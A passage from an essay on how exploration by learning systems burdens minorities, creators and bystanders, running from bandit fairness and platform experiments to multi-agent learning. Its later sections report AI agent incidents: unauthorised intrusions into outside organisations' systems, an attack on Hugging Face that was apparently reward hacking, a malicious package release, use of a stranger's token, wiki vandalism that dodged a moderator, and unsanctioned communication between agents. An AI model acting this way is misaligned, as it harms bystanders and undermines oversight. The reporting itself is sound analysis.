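Here n is the number of trips over that bridge so far, and f sets how much the app explores. Suppose there are a million users, and drivers arrive on time in 50 per cent of trips over the top bridge and 49.9 per cent over the bottom one. With f at 7.5, just above the minimum that the proof requires, the scores near the end are roughly:

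| Who uses the app | Top bridge | Bottom bridge | Where the app sends users with a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 950,000 trips, score 0.508 | 50,000 trips, score 0.533 | Bottom, the worse bridge |
| The minority alone | 2,500 trips, score 0.650 | 47,500 trips, score 0.533 | Top, the better bridge |

When everyone uses the app, the majority's trips provide so much data on the top bridge that the app explores the bottom one instead. About 2,500 people have a choice, and each one's chance of arriving on time falls by 0.001, for a total loss of 2.5 on-time arrivals.

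For T users, Raghavan and colleagues set the difference between the bridges at 1/√T. They prove that the minority's regret grows at least in proportion to √T when everyone uses the app, but stays below a fixed amount when the minority uses it alone. With 100 million users instead of a million, the loss in the example rises from 2.5 to 25. The effect reverses if the bottom bridge is better, because the majority's presence then sends people to that bridge, while the minority alone would have regret that grows with √T.

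No algorithm can avoid the problem in both versions. If each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, any algorithm's expected minority regret grows at least in proportion to √T, even if the algorithm ignores the majority's trips. This is because the difference between the bridges is too small to detect reliably. Each trip adds at most 3.5/T to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of evidence, so T trips add at most 3.5, however large T is. An algorithm that does well whenever the top bridge is better will therefore do badly when the bottom one is.

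The harm in this example is tiny, and it depends on a difference that shrinks as the number of users grows. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example "somewhat pathological" for this reason. They show that if the difference stays fixed while the number of users grows without limit, no group loses in the long run from another's presence. The bridge example does show that extra data can do harm, but it is weaker evidence that real minorities lose much in this way.

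### Platforms that never explore on purpose

Raghavan and colleagues also describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. A greedy learner, which always chooses the option that looks best so far, avoids imposing this burden but can get stuck. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) recounts a classic example. Suppose two clips please 60 and 40 per cent of viewers, and the platform tries each of them once. There is a 16 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the better clip fails and the worse one succeeds. The better clip then has an average of 0, and the worse clip's average will always stay above 0, so the platform shows the worse clip forever.

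Varied data can prevent this. Raghavan and colleagues consider rewards that are a weighted sum of an option's features, such as a route's length on motorways and on side streets. If every feature varies randomly from one user to the next, the majority's presence barely harms the minority under a greedy learner that updates in batches. That learner serves the minority almost as well as any algorithm could, whether the algorithm learns from everyone or only from the minority.

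This works because ordinary trips provide information that would otherwise require exploration. If one trip has 2 kilometres of motorway and 6 of side streets, and another has 6 and 2, the average of their results estimates the result of a trip with 4 of each, even if nobody has taken one. This does not work for the two bridges, because every trip crosses one or the other.

The condition is least plausible for people with rare needs. Steps along a walking route hardly matter to most users, so an app can learn little from their trips about how much steps matter to someone in a wheelchair. A greedy app might keep sending wheelchair users to the wrong entrance because it has too few of their trips to learn from.

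Users might also explore for their own benefit. A person who uses an AI tool several times in a row has a reason to try an unfamiliar way of prompting it early. Banihashem and colleagues model people who each make a few choices between two options, see everyone's past results and care only about their own. The group always has some chance of abandoning the better option after a few tries, so the expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of users. This holds whether each person cares about their total, best or worst result. So unless the data are varied enough, somebody has to explore for the sake of others.

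### Dividing the burden

Dividing exploration so that the total loss is smallest can be very unfair. In an example adapted from Baek and Farias, a restaurant app serves two neighbourhoods. Diners in both can reach a new restaurant, which is actually worth 0 points to a diner on average. The best alternative is worth 0.5 points in neighbourhood A and 0.7 points in neighbourhood B. The app already recommends these alternatives, but it has to send some people to the new restaurant to learn that it is worse.

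With results that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a reliable learner needs about 2 ln T/Δ² visits to the worse restaurant over T diners, where Δ is the gap between the restaurants. Take T as 22,000, so that ln T is about 10. Neighbourhood A alone needs 80 visits (2 × 10/0.5²), which lose its diners 40 points. Neighbourhood B alone needs 41 visits and loses 28.6 points. If the neighbourhoods share results, 80 visits are enough for both, and the app can divide them in different ways:

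| Division of the visits | Loss in A | Loss in B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing of results | 40.0 | 28.6 | 68.6 |
| Lowest total loss | 40.0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| Nash bargaining | 29.8 | 14.3 | 44.1 |
| Smallest loss for the worse-off group | 23.3 | 23.3 | 46.7 |

A diner from A loses 0.5 points per visit and a diner from B loses 0.7, so the total loss is lowest when only diners from A go. All the gains from sharing then go to neighbourhood B, although neighbourhood A already had the worse restaurant. Baek and Farias prove that whenever one group's best option is worse than every other group's, any algorithm with the lowest possible long-run regret leaves that group no better off than if it had learned alone.

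A standard optimistic algorithm produces this result without any instruction to favour B. The new restaurant's score rises slowly while nobody goes there. When it passes 0.5, the app sends somebody from A, and the bad result brings the score down again, so it almost never reaches 0.7, the level at which the app would send somebody from B. In a simulation of 3,000 visits, B's losses had almost stopped growing after about 200 visits.

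Nash bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, chooses the division with the largest product of gains:

$$\max\;\prod_{g}\big(\text{loss of group } g \text{ alone}-\text{loss of group } g \text{ when sharing}\big)$$

In the example, A gains 10.2 points and B gains 14.3, so the product is about 146. The division with the lowest total loss gives A no gain, so its product is 0. Nash showed that maximizing the product is the only rule that meets four conditions, including that groups in identical positions gain equally and that no group could gain more without another gaining less. Baek and Farias's algorithm keeps estimating the fair division and lets a group explore an option only while that group has done less than its share of the exploration.

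This raises the total loss from 40 points to 44.1, or by about 10 per cent. In Baek and Farias's simulation, the increase was smaller, at 4.7 per cent after 3,000 visits. They also measure how much of the benefit of sharing is lost to fairness. The share was 6.5 per cent in the simulation, and the median was 1.5 to 7.3 per cent in randomly generated problems with between 3 and 50 groups. It rose to between 33 and 52 per cent in a deliberately lopsided arrangement, where one group could use every option and the others only two each. The share lost to fairness therefore depends heavily on which options each group can use.

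Baek and Farias also applied the method to records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can cause severe harm, such as a bleed or a clot. They grouped patients by race and age and found that bargaining spread the benefit of shared learning more evenly, with a small increase in total regret. Even so, dividing the burden of exploration evenly would not be enough to justify giving a patient a dangerous dose.

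Another approach is to minimise the largest group loss. In the restaurant example, each neighbourhood then loses 23.3 points, and the total loss is about 17 per cent above the minimum. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (Blanchard and Goyal, 2025) presents an algorithm for this goal. In each round, the algorithm lists the options that might still be best for some group and spreads trials of them across the groups, while limiting how much each group can lose in that round. Blanchard and Goyal prove that its worst-case result is close to the best possible.

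The benefit of sharing results depends on how much the groups' options overlap, and there is none if they have no options in common. If all the groups have the same options, each group's worst-case regret is divided by roughly the square root of the number of groups, so with 100 groups it falls to about a tenth of what it would be alone. Like the individual limits for pedestrians, this approach keeps a low average from hiding one group's heavy loss, but it does not protect individuals within a group.

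In the division with the lowest total loss, neighbourhood B free rides on A. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) compares someone who learns alone with someone who watches another person explore. The lone learner's regret grows with the logarithm of time, while the free rider's can stay below a constant. The free rider often needs to see only which options the explorer chooses, not how they turn out, because a competent explorer eventually settles on the best one. Advertisers already use paid services that track where their competitors' advertisements appear.

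Nash bargaining is hard to extend to bystanders because it requires every party to gain. Bystanders, the opposite of free riders, bear the burden of exploration without benefiting from it. A woman at a bus stop gains nothing from a robot's trials, however the company divides them. The company would have to compensate her, for instance by paying for a better pavement, before the method could apply.

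A platform can also promise that no user should expect to lose by following its advice. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) forbids a system to recommend any action that has a lower expected value, given the system's information, than the user's own choice. If a diner would have chosen a restaurant with an expected value of 6 points, the app may suggest an untried one with an expected value of 6.5, even though it could turn out to be terrible. The rule excludes a restaurant with an expected value of 5, no matter how much later diners would learn from the visit. Bahar and colleagues prove that an algorithm can obey this rule, give users good reason to follow its suggestions, and still approach the best attainable performance as more people use it.

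The rule uses the person's own choice as the default policy, which is easier to defend than one the operator picks. But it cannot protect every restaurant owner. When the app sends a diner somewhere new, another restaurant loses a customer, so unless people eat out more, some owner will do worse than without exploration.

### Exploration slots on a video platform

In an A/B test, employees choose two versions of a product, assign people to them at random and compare the results after a set period. A system that explores automatically decides at every request whether to show something uncertain, and its exploration has no end date. Much of the evidence about automatic exploration comes from A/B tests that compare a system that explores with one that does not.

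*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports such tests on one of the largest short-video platforms, which has billions of users. The exploring version reserved some slots for videos that were new or had few positive responses. Once a video had received enough positive responses, it was no longer eligible for the reserved slots and had to compete with the other videos.

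An ordinary A/B test would have missed the effect on videos, because both groups of users draw on the same collection. If exploration makes a video popular with one group, the other group soon sees it too. Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users. For example, 5 per cent of users saw only the 5 per cent of videos assigned to them.

They counted the videos that did well after leaving the reserved slots. With exploration, 119.4 per cent more videos received over 100 positive responses within a week, and 58.5 per cent more received over 1,000. Over three months, the number that passed thresholds from 10,000 to 10 million responses rose by about 50 per cent. The gap kept widening, partly because creators in the exploring group made more successful videos. New and little-known creators benefited from exploration without having asked for it.

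The effect on users was harder to establish. Su and colleagues note that uncertain recommendations often reduce engagement in the short term. In a separate four-week test, they hid a random share of all videos from each user, and the drop in satisfied daily users grew over time. They infer that a larger stock of successful videos would have the opposite effect. That inference is plausible but indirect, since adding newly discovered videos may not be the reverse of removing random ones. They also warn that the relationship may hold only over a limited range.

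They also tested a bandit algorithm that explores throughout the ranking instead of in reserved slots. It replaces each video's predicted score with a random draw, which varies more when the system is less certain. In a six-week test on 0.3 per cent of traffic, positive responses to fresh videos rose by 1.2 to 2.6 per cent, depending on the age of the videos, and the number of satisfied daily users increased. Because all users shared one collection of videos, the test could not measure the algorithm's effect on creators.

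*Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a platform where creators upload more than 4 million videos a day. The system picks 200 possible viewers for each new upload, and the platform sets aside 2 per cent of all exposures for these matches. One measure of success is how much exposure and feedback new uploads receive. Another is the number of creators active each day, which rises too slowly for a single experiment to detect.

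Neither measure would show which creators lose the 2 per cent. If the loss fell evenly, a creator with 50,000 views a day would lose about 1,000. It might instead fall mainly on creators in the middle of the ranking, whose videos are the easiest to replace. Su and colleagues limited harm to users by keeping the effect on their experience roughly neutral. To set a similar limit for established creators, the platform would first have to measure their losses.

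### The cost of testing on creators

An ordinary A/B test can also harm creators, even when no algorithm is exploring. Suppose two similar creators each have 50 viewers a day, and a platform tests a boost on one of them. The boosted creator rises to 60 viewers and the other falls to 40. Comparing the two gives a gain of 50 per cent (60 against 40), but this counts the other creator's loss as part of the benefit. If the platform boosted both creators, each would presumably return to 50.

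Budgets cause the same problem between viewers. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, a 2024 paper on testing promotion algorithms, points out that a limited promotion budget links the test group to everyone else. If a campaign pays for 10,000 views, every view that goes to the test group leaves one fewer for other viewers.

Separate submarkets, like those of Su and colleagues, prevent this, but they leave each viewer with fewer creators. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Every group in the test had the same recommendation policy, and only the number of available creators differed. One group of viewers could see new content from 70 per cent of creators, and another from only 10 per cent. The second group spent 12.3 per cent less time on new content and watched 19.0 per cent fewer stories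 to the end. When the platform isolated 2 per cent of viewers with 2 per cent of creators, these two measures were 29.8 and 41.8 per cent lower.

A smaller collection still fills the feed, but the best available match for each viewer is worse. Shen and colleagues approximate the loss as:

$$L=1-p^{1/\alpha}$$

Here p is the share of content that remains, and α is lower when the best matches stand out more from the rest. For completed stories, α was 9.2, so the formula gives the measured loss of 19 per cent when the collection is cut to a seventh (from 70 to 10 per cent of creators). For the smallest group, it predicts a loss of 32 per cent, which is too low. The formula has no term for the size of the platform, so if it is right, growth would not reduce the loss from such tests. Shen and colleagues cannot confirm this from their data, because other slowly declining formulas fit about as well.

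They also found that creators with an isolated audience of 10 per cent of viewers received 32.1 per cent less viewing time for new content than creators whose audience was 70 per cent of viewers. When the isolated group was 2 per cent of viewers and creators, the drop was 46.3 per cent. Creators posted 2.4 per cent less in the 10 per cent group and 3.6 per cent less in the 2 per cent group. Viewers with the smaller collection spent 0.4 per cent more time on established content, so some attention moved from new creators to those who already had an audience.

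These losses come from the design of the test, and an exploring algorithm would not necessarily cause them. But platforms use such tests to decide how to explore, and the creators in those tests have no say. Shen and colleagues did not report lost income, and they left the question of whether creators quit for a separate study.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A temporary intervention can also change what a recommender learns. For one week in 2022, a large short-video platform promoted clips in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed, boosting them between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10 per cent of users. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found that late-night use in this group rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks after the campaign.

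The campaign changed at most about one in 400 of the videos a user received each day. Luo and colleagues attribute the large effect to forced exploration. Before the campaign, the system rarely showed some users anything related to celebrities, so it had little chance to learn that they would enjoy it. The reminders supplied the missing data, and the system kept recommending related entertainment after the boost ended. Employees designed the trial, but the recommender learned from it automatically.

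The clips might instead have worked as advertisements for celebrity content. Luo and colleagues found that recommendations shifted mainly towards celebrity-related categories, while people became more willing to watch what they were shown in almost every category. A better recommender would explain this pattern more fully than a greater interest in celebrities would, but the clips may still have had some advertising effect.

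The changes affected creators who had nothing to do with the campaign. Over the following eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the treated users' recommendations rose by 3.9 per cent, while the shares of videos about books, cars and farming fell by 2.4, 1.8 and 1.5 per cent. Because these users watched more overall, a smaller share did not always mean fewer views. Plays of car videos hardly changed, but plays of farming videos fell by 0.44 per cent, or about 15,000 a day for every million treated users. Most farming creators would barely notice the loss, and none could have traced it to a sleep campaign.

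Users outside the campaign were probably affected too. The recommender learns from everyone's behaviour, and a clip that becomes popular with treated users can rise in other people's rankings. This would make the two groups more alike, so the measured effect would be too small. Luo and colleagues argue that such spillovers were limited, because the campaign was small and recommendations depend most on each person's own history. They did not measure the spillovers, and the usual comparison could not have measured them because it treats the other 90 per cent of users as unaffected.

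The researchers measured how long people used the app, but not how long they slept or whether they were glad to have stayed up. They describe the effect on users' welfare as an open question. The data also don't cover the people who live with those users. If a parent watches videos until 3 a.m., a child may have a worse morning, but the platform records only the parent's increased activity.

Sellers are easier to include, although none of these field experiments tracked them. A marketplace already records how often it shows each shop's goods and how many the shop sells, so it could compare a shop's sales with and without exploration and limit the loss to any one shop. It has no such record for a user's family or friends, and collecting one would mean monitoring people who never signed up.

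## Other AI systems as bystanders

A learner's trial actions can also harm other software. Another company's delivery robot may be using the same pavement, or a shopping program may rely on prices from a website where the learner is testing new ones. If the other system is learning too, it will treat the effects of these actions as training data and change its behaviour. *Reactivity and safe learning in multi-agent systems* (2006) describes each learner's surroundings as non-stationary, meaning that an action that worked last week may not work this week.

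### How one random move can teach a bad habit

Suppose robots A and B, owned by different companies, keep a shared map of blocked pavements. Each morning, each robot either cooperates, by surveying half the district and relying on the other for the rest, or surveys the whole district alone. If both cooperate, each scores 4. A robot that works alone scores 3 whatever the other does. A robot that cooperates while the other works alone has only half a map and scores 0.

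Each robot keeps an estimate of what cooperating is worth, starting at 4. After each day on which it cooperates, it moves the estimate halfway towards the score it got. It cooperates while the estimate is above 3. On day 2, robot A takes a random action:

| Day | A | B | Scores (A, B) | Estimates afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| 2 | Works alone (random) | Cooperates | 3, 0 | 4, 2 |
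| 3 | Cooperates | Works alone | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |
| 4 onwards | Works alone | Works alone | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Over the 100 days that start with the random move, B loses 103 points compared with steady cooperation: 4 on the first day and 1 on each of the other 99. A penalty that counts only the immediate effect of each action would miss the 99 points lost after the first day. To count them, a program that compares what happened with what would have happened under a default policy would have to simulate how B learns as well as how it moves.

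B can't easily unlearn the habit by experimenting. If it tries cooperating on a random day, A will be working alone, so B scores 0 and its estimate falls to 1. Both robots would have to try cooperating on the same day. If each does so 5 per cent of the time, that happens about once in 400 days. Even then, one good day would raise an estimate of 2 only to 3, which isn't enough to break the habit.

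B could instead adjust its estimate more slowly. If it moved a tenth of the way toward each day's result, one bad day would lower the estimate to 3.6, and it would take three in a row to bring it below 3. But B would also take longer to react if A had stopped cooperating for good, and would lose 3 points a day until it reacted. *Reactivity and safe learning in multi-agent systems* identifies this trade-off between reacting quickly and not being misled by noise, and proposes a method that uses feedback to adjust how quickly an agent reacts.

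Bad habits can also spread among language-model agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, summarises a Google DeepMind paper in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and cheating suddenly spread through the group. Other agents tried to stop it but lacked the tools to do so.

The simplest measure of harm to a software bystander is lost task performance, such as B's 103 points. This loss matters because people own the system or rely on it. Company B's customers may get their parcels late, and its engineers may spend a week looking for a fault that the robot doesn't have. Some harms don't reduce task performance at all. For example, a server can keep working normally after an intruder has copied its owner's private files.

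### What theory guarantees

Many proofs that a learner will find a good policy assume that its surroundings follow fixed rules, which isn't true when they include another learner. Some algorithms guarantee that, whatever the other agents do, the learner's long-run average reward will be almost as high as if it had always taken the best single action, given what the others actually did.

This guarantee protects the learner but not the bystander, and even the learner may gain little from it. From day 4 in the example, neither robot has any regret by this measure, because working alone scores 3 against a robot that works alone, while cooperating would score 0. Yet each robot scores one point a day less than it would if both cooperated.

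A software bystander can't rely on better learning to protect itself. *Reactivity and safe learning in multi-agent systems* argues that nobody can design a learner that deliberately avoids exploitation by others. It analyses an algorithm designed to exploit simpler opponents and shows how those opponents can exploit it.

An operator that trains a whole team can protect its members in ways that it can't protect a system belonging to someone else. It can limit the harm to each member with a constrained Markov game, let only one robot experiment at a time, and test every update against the behaviour of the others.

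For example, one method described earlier lets each update use up at most half of the remaining safety margin. Suppose robot A has a margin of 0.4 in expected cost, and its nightly update uses 0.2. If company B updates its own robot to drive faster that same night, adding another 0.3, the total exceeds the limit by 0.1. Robot A's algorithm followed its rule, but the proof is valid only if no policy other than A's changes. A designer could allow for B's update by knowing the most that B's behaviour can change overnight, just as some safety filters use a limit on walking speed. Rival companies have little reason to publish such a limit, and may not know it themselves.

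### Whose score a benchmark counts

Melting Pot is a widely used set of multi-agent tests. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), it has more than 50 simulated worlds and over 250 test scenarios, in which the agents under test (the focal population) meet unfamiliar agents (the background population). The background agents are in much the same position as bystanders.

Melting Pot's main score is the average return of the focal agents alone. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which introduced the benchmark, suggests the background agents' average return as a secondary measure, because a fall could be a sign of harm to the wider population and might indicate how the trained agents would affect people. It also suggests measuring inequality among the background agents, to see whether they share any benefit or harm fairly.

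A benchmark that reports only the focal agents' score can hide a large loss to the background agents. Suppose two focal agents and six background agents would each score 10 if they got along. If a new algorithm raises the focal agents to 14 and lowers the background agents to 7, the benchmark records a 40 per cent improvement, although the total has fallen from 80 to 70. *Melting Pot 2.0* gives a practical reason for not using the total, which is always zero in worlds where one side's gain is the other's loss. This is a good reason to keep the two scores separate, but it doesn't justify leaving the background agents' score out of the published results.

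Even the background score would leave out harm during learning, because the focal agents finish their training before they meet the background agents.

### Agents on shared websites

Language-model agents can now edit web pages, publish code and buy things, so a mistake can affect whoever else uses the same service. Operators have several ways to limit the damage.

The safest option is to let the agent practise on a copy of a website, shop or code host, where a wrong order or a deleted file affects nobody. This works only while the agent stays inside the copy. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access,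 but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

Claude mostly treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise. In four of the runs, an older model continued its attack even after recognising that its target was real, while the newest model stopped once it realised this. A realistic copy therefore adds a risk, because an agent told that everything around it is fake has less reason to be careful when it meets something real. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third, so a count based on victims' complaints would have missed at least two.

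Operators can also limit an agent's permissions, such as by letting it read a website but not change it. If these limits fail, a site that anyone can edit offers little protection. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents turned a little-used German programming wiki into a message board during a web research task. Fortune (2026) reported more than 15,000 edits by AI agents.

According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, a human moderator cleaned up the wiki on 2 June, but two weeks later the agents started editing again and made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ.

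A rate limit that capped how many actions each agent could take in a given time might not have helped. A thousand agents making two edits a day each would produce 14,000 edits a week, although no single agent would look unusual. To protect a small website, the limit has to cover all of an operator's agents together.

Spending limits prevent expensive mistakes, but many harmful actions are free. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude needed a phone number to open an email account and tried to get money to buy the number, but failed. It then found a free email provider that let it continue, and published a malicious software package. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Taking it down could not undo what it had already done there, so operators may require approval before steps like publishing, paying or deleting.

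Human approval is slow when there are many agents. Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, logged more than 17,000 events in the July 2026 attack described below. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would have taken a person about 140 hours. Some operators therefore have a second model review risky actions. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI said that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Using the software and instructions from its public products also made OpenAI's models more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems in a new version of the test.

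These results are preliminary and come from the company that made the models, and the reviewer was judging attacks that had already happened. OpenAI had also left these protections off during the original test to measure everything the models could do. A protection that works in a finished product doesn't protect bystanders if the operator turns it off for research.

An agent also needs a safe way to stop, like the braking fallback of a delivery robot. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a fourth case, which Anthropic's first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had set up the test incorrectly. The model tried to give up seven more times, then kept looking for a solution, broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one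 person's private information. A working way to stop would probably have prevented this. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a large round of tests with ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but the isolation failed. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

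Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among these 198. METR concluded that the agents were looking for a general way to fool the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for answers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the scorer did not include the check the agents were trying to get around, so the attack did not improve their scores.

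The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines between 11 and 13 July, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models or data on its platform. The company still had to close the security holes, rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. Most of the harm was exposed information and extra work, so lost task performance would be a poor measure of it.

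Safeguards meant to stop people misusing commercial AI models made the clean-up harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with these models, but the safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use an openly available model on its own computers instead.

Hugging Face was one of several bystanders. OpenAI (2026) said in its public notice that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it had found a few more such accounts in other evaluations. It said it was notifying the services' owners. The people whose accounts the agents used had even less influence over the test than Hugging Face did.

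Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies then investigated together. Hugging Face's staff had to do the same work whether or not the intrusion was malicious, though the lack of malice may matter in deciding how to punish OpenAI.

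OpenAI had an earlier chance to step in when its security software flagged unusual activity during an ExploitGym run on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that the run could continue. The company stopped the tests after another alert on 19 July. The next day it linked its agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had already made public. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible. It has since promised stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its agents' reasoning.

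California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the disputed practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

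### Was this exploration?

Some of the agents' behaviour fits the usual definition of exploration, which is accepting a possible loss to gain information. METR found that agents joined experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents.

The break-in as a whole is a less clear example of exploration by a learning system. ExploitGym was an evaluation, so the results were not being used to update the models, although the agents did learn from one another's messages. Most of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face because it looked like the best way to pass the test. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

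The difference affects which protections could work. Many safe-exploration methods deal with a learner that doesn't know which actions are dangerous. But some of these agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on, so better predictions of the consequences would not have stopped them. A constraint against entering other people's systems might have stopped them if training had made it strong enough, as might a filter outside their control.

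### Harm during training

Exploration in the strict sense took place earlier, while OpenAI was training its models. OpenAI reports that on 13 May 2026, an agent in a training experiment could not find a file it needed. The agent came across an access token that a Hugging Face user had accidentally exposed online, and used it to search for the file. OpenAI reports no damage, but the incident shows that a language model can use a stranger's account while it is still learning.

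Training also rewarded some agents for getting around obstacles in ways OpenAI had not intended. If a tool was missing or broken, an agent might probe other parts of the system, solve the task and receive a reward, which made it more likely to probe again. Such probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack.

The agents also changed what other agents learned, as robot A did with its random move. Some left notes in shared systems, often as reminders to themselves or to test how the systems worked. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and began to communicate in the same places. OpenAI says that training then reinforced this habit. In the run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. These agents all belonged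 to one operator, so they were fellow learners rather than bystanders. However, their habit probably contributed to the attack two months later on Hugging Face, which was a bystander.

Both companies responded by pausing some of their training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it added live monitoring and strengthened their isolation. By 1 September it had restarted most of them but was keeping some closed until staff reviewed them or new monitoring tools were ready.

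## Unknown preferences and missing consent

After the July attack, Hugging Face could list what it had lost, including private code and the hours its staff spent rebuilding machines. A learner meant to avoid harm needs such a list beforehand, with a number for each item. For the woman at the bus stop, the designer would have to know that the robot affects her, which effects matter to her, and how many points each is worth. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that a designer can get this information by watching a place over time, running simulations, or collecting answers from many people online. They warn that if the information is wrong, the designer may believe that a policy protects people's wellbeing when it doesn't.

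### Finding out what a stranger wants

Fixed limits need the least information about bystanders. A filter that keeps a robot half a metre from everyone works the same way for a stranger as for a neighbour. But such limits usually assume a typical body, and a bump that would not hurt most adults could knock over someone with poor balance.

An operator can also watch what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward from behaviour, often assumes that people choose what is better for them more reliably when more is at stake. One common formula gives the probability that a pedestrian steps aside:

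$$P(\text{steps aside})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-bL}}$$

Here L is the number of points she would lose by staying where she is, and b measures how closely her behaviour follows her interests. If the robot doesn't bother her, L is 0 and she steps aside half the time. If bL is 2, she steps aside 88 per cent of the time. Seeing her step aside once therefore favours the second explanation by only 1.76 to 1 (0.88/0.5). Starting from even odds, the robot would need to see her step aside six times in a row before the odds passed 20 to 1, and it may never meet her again. Those six encounters would also be exploration that bothers her, because the robot would have to come too close to learn what distance she minds.

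The robot could combine the behaviour of many passers-by, but it would learn only what most people want. Someone who stands still may not mind the robot, or she may be blind and unaware that it is coming.

People's surroundings also contain evidence of what they wanted. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues published a method that infers preferences from the scene a robot finds when it arrives. If a vase is still standing in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it, so the robot should too. Suppose the robot on the pavement finds an unmarked strip of new grass that 100 people have passed. If nobody cared about the grass and one person in 20 cut across it, the chance of finding it unmarked would be only 0.6 per cent (0.95¹⁰⁰).

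This inference fails if a gardener took down a fence that morning. The system can also mistake a lack of power for a lack of interest. A street without dropped kerbs looks as if nobody there needs them, although a wheelchair user may have been asking the council for them for years.

More directly, the robot could play a message asking whether it may pass. A pedestrian's clear "no" would be better evidence of her preference than a model of the average pedestrian. But the question interrupts her, and a robot that asked everyone it met would be a nuisance. She may also find it hard to judge a manoeuvre she has never seen. A survey avoids these interruptions but can miss rare needs. If one resident in 100 uses a wheelchair, a random survey of 100 residents has a 37 per cent chance of including no wheelchair users (0.99¹⁰⁰).

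Software owners can state their wishes in advance, for example by publishing rules for automated visitors to a website. These statements help only if the learner obeys them. The moderator who deleted the agents' pages from the German wiki was clearly objecting, but the agents responded by making backup copies.

Representatives can speak for people whom the robot will meet only once. Medical researchers often set up community advisory boards, and US rules require researchers to consult the community before emergency research on patients who cannot consent. Steel (2026) explains in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that the regulator expects researchers to consider the community's views but does not require them to follow those views.

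Consultation can fail even when researchers hold many meetings. Before a trial of an HIV-prevention drug in Cambodia in the early 2000s, the public demanded post-trial insurance for participants, which the US funder could not promise. The researchers pursued the matter privately, and people at the meetings felt stonewalled. After a public controversy, the Cambodian authorities cancelled the trial.

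It is also hard to decide whom a board should represent. Steel discusses a French trial that gave gay men an antibiotic to prevent sexually transmitted infections. The trial could affect not only gay men who did not take part but everyone else, because resistant bacteria spread. On the delivery robot's street, residents could elect a board, but the woman at the bus stop may live in another town.

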